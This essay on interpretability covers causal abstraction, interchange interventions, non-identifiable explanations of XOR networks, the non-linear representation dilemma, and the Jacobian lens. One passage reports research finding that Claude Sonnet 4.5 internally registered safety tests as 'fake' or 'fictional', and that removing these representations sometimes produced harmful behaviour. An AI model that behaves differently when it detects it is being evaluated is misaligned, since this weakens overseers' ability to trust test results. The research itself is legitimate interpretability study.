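Researchers often want to label several parts of a network and say that together they carry out an algorithm. *Causal abstraction* is a formal test of such claims. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if parts of the network correspond to the algorithm's steps, and changing a part always has the same effect as changing the corresponding step.

A tiny network shows why the changes are necessary. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and it answers "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. The network works like this:

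- p = x₁ + x₂
- q = 2 − x₁ − x₂
- output = the smaller of p and q, with anything above 0 counting as "yes"

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 (no) |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (yes) |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 (no) |

Two sets of labels fit every row. On the "at least one" reading, a p of 1 or more means "at least one input is 1", a q of 1 or more means "at least one input is 0", and the network answers "yes" if both statements are true. On the "both" reading, a p of 2 means "both inputs are 1", a q of 2 means "both inputs are 0", and the network answers "yes" if neither statement is true.

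If we run the network with both inputs at 0 but replace p with its value from a run in which one input was 1, then p is 1 and q is still 2, so the network answers "yes". The "at least one" reading predicts this. The "both" reading predicts "no", because q still indicates that both inputs are 0. The "both" reading is therefore wrong about how the network works, even though it fits every possible input. The "at least one" reading passes all tests of this kind, since the smaller of two numbers is above 0 exactly when both are.

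An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a network's state with the state that part has on another input. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these interventions in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They call an explanation *identifiable*, a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that passes. They trained a network to compute XOR. With two layers of three units, it was small enough for a program to check the possible explanations systematically.

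In one search, the researchers began with the network and found 85 *circuits*, parts of it that give all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logical step such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. In the other search, they began with two algorithms for XOR and looked for parts of the network that matched the steps with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

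As the size of each layer increased from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. Selecting for simplicity didn't narrow them to one either.

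Some of this abundance comes from weak tests. In the network where B takes over if someone disables M, M alone or B alone reproduces the output for any positive input, so both count as perfect circuits, though only M produced the output in the normal run. Likewise, the researchers checked their readings of the units against activations on the XOR data, and the "both" reading of p and q would seem to pass that kind of check.

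The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed interventions. A few may be compatible. The same intermediate result can appear in one layer and again in the next, and Méloux and colleagues count these as rival explanations, though both could be correct. But matches with two different algorithms still conflict, because the algorithms have different intermediate results.

These are toy networks, and the researchers could not search a large one exhaustively. But they also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

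### Any algorithm in any network

In most trained networks, single units don't correspond to the steps of an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained on a task that psychologists have also given to children and chimpanzees. The network receives two pairs of objects and must classify the pairs as alike or not, where alike means that both contain matching objects or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the results. Researchers could not find these steps in any sets of units, but did find them after *rotating* the activations, which is a simple way of recombining units.

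To run such a test, researchers apply an *alignment map* φ to the activations *h*, replace the part that supposedly holds a step, and convert the result back:

*h*′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(*h*)))

The result depends on how complicated φ may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof covers interventions that use values the network can reach from real inputs, and it makes some fairly weak assumptions, such as that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that some state of each layer leads to each possible output. Roughly, one can then design a φ that recovers the input, includes the algorithm's response to it, and selects a state that leads to that response. Researchers who use such a φ attribute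 to the network a computation that φ itself performs.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the kind of sentence Wang and colleagues had used to test GPT-2 small, such as the one about Mary, John and the drink. The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order in which the names recur. When φ was a neural network, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

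With linear maps, which include rotations, accuracy was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model and rose roughly as the model's own performance did. This suggests that linear maps reveal something the model learned in training. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. But linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they too may contribute part of the solution.

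Testing a map on new names can also reveal a bad match. The complicated map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the sentences used to fit φ. It had captured something about the names in the fitting sentences rather than a general step in the model's calculation.

### True matches that explain nothing

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that a network does implement every algorithm that matches it, even through a very complicated φ, because we can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much, because a good explanation should also help people predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. For example, if a network has a general step for "these two match", it should handle pairs of arrows as well as pairs of faces. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that steps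 located with linear maps help predict how a model behaves on variants of a task.

They make an exception for someone who wants to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, where they find it hard to see what more anyone could ask for than a causal match. This exception seems too generous, because someone who asks why a model gave a particular answer wants to know which properties of its state mattered, and a method that finds the same step in a model with random weights cannot show this.

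A perfect fit isn't always desirable either. Suppose the network treats one mismatched pair, a circle and an oval, as matching. If we label the relevant state "these match", the network has misrepresented the pair, which explains its wrong answer. If we label it "these match, or they are a circle and an oval", the label fits perfectly and the network has made no mistake at this step. Most people would prefer the simpler label, and Geiger and colleagues suggest this is because simple algorithms may predict more, and they let us say what the system is getting wrong. If that preference is right, the best-fitting description is not always the best one, and we need some standard besides fit to choose between descriptions.

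### New words for machine concepts

A label may also be wrong because no existing word is right. In *We Can't Understand AI using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that machines' concepts differ from people's, so researchers should invent words for the machines' concepts. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activation corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and his co-authors would call what it responds to "sentimentₘ" (M for "machine"), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

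They give an example of people learning such concepts, in which researchers extracted unfamiliar patterns of play from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. In an experiment of their own, they trained a new word, "goodₘ", on the answers that a Gemma model rated highest among its own. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not goodₘ", the model refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Through the new word, they discovered that refusals were often the answers the model had rated lowest. The word had a modest effect on the ratings, with "extremely goodₘ" answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not goodₘ" ones 3.2.

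This resembles Ruben's claim that theories explain by supplying a deeper vocabulary. But chemistry connects "hydrocarbon" to fragility and decay, while a new word learned only from examples has few such connections. Saying that a model praised a poem because the poem was goodₘ is at first not much better than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. The word begins to explain when people find out what goodₘ answers have in common and what follows from it.

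The authors consider the objection that existing words are enough if we accept long descriptions. They agree that a long description may always be possible, but argue that it would be too clumsy to use or to combine with other words. If they are right, new words make explanations easier to state and discover, but don't let us explain anything we couldn't explain before. Familiar words carry a more serious risk, because a word like "sentiment" suggests connections that may be false of the machine.

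### States that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, obtain labels without collecting texts that activate a feature. They calculate which words an internal state makes the model more likely to say. For each layer, they work out how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, at the current word and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix *J* for the layer. They then turn the activations *h* into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

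scores = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*)

Here *W* is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, and "norm" is a standard rescaling. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix like *J*. The averaging separates what a state generally disposes the model to say from its effect on one prompt. For example, if a state promotes "Austin" on the Dallas prompt but "Texas" across prompts in general, the lens should label it "Texas".

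When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens produced words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests, it produced "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that was otherwise absent, which is evidence that they affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers suppressed all such verbalizable representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The paper compares these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access in people, but takes no position on whether models have experiences.

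For these states, a fixed calculation selects the label, so less depends on the researcher's choice of examples. But "this state disposes the model to say 'Texas'" is a claim about the state's effects. It is weaker than "the model represents Texas", which also requires the state to carry information about Texas. Labels can also be ambiguous, since a word such as "fake" could refer to the test, a character in it or a document the model has just read.

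The lens is also limited to single items in the model's vocabulary (words or pieces of words), although the researchers describe extensions to phrases. Its results are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers, and it misses most of the model's features. It is therefore least useful for concepts that have no name yet, which are the ones Hewitt and colleagues want new words for.

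### One correct description or several

If several descriptions of a network pass the same tests, one response is that they can all be correct. Schuster and Boge take a "strongly pluralist" view, on which different explanations of the same thing suit different purposes. This is convincing when the descriptions are at different levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which are what a system computes and why, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical implementation. "The value is 7" belongs near the bottom and "the model represents Texas" in the middle, so both can be correct.

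The XOR results are a problem for this response because the rival algorithms are at the same level. Méloux and colleagues mention two defences. One is the pragmatic point that if an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter that others do too. The other is an analogy with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

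The opposite response is that researchers who can't choose between rival descriptions haven't yet explained anything. This fits the view of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that a network's internal structure contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour. On Ruben's account, too, a description must do more than pass a test to explain behaviour, since a "because" sentence is false if it cites a feature that made no difference.

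The right response seems to depend on whether any possible test could distinguish the rival descriptions. The two readings of p and q fitted every input, but a single intervention showed that one was false, so it would have been a mistake to call both correct beforehand. The same is true of the complicated maps, which failed on new names, and of "Texas" and "a city in Texas", which one sentence can distinguish. Pluralism is more plausible for descriptions that would agree on every input and every intervention, as the two versions of mechanics do. Nobody has shown that most of the rivals in the XOR network agree in this way.

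A description can explain an output even before the evidence has ruled out its rivals. Before anyone had intervened, someone who said that p registers "at least one input is 1" would have been right but unable to justify the claim. The remaining rivals are a reason to doubt that researchers know which description explains an output, but not to conclude that none does. Readers can better judge the claim that a model answered "Austin" because it represented Texas if they are told which other labels the tests have excluded.
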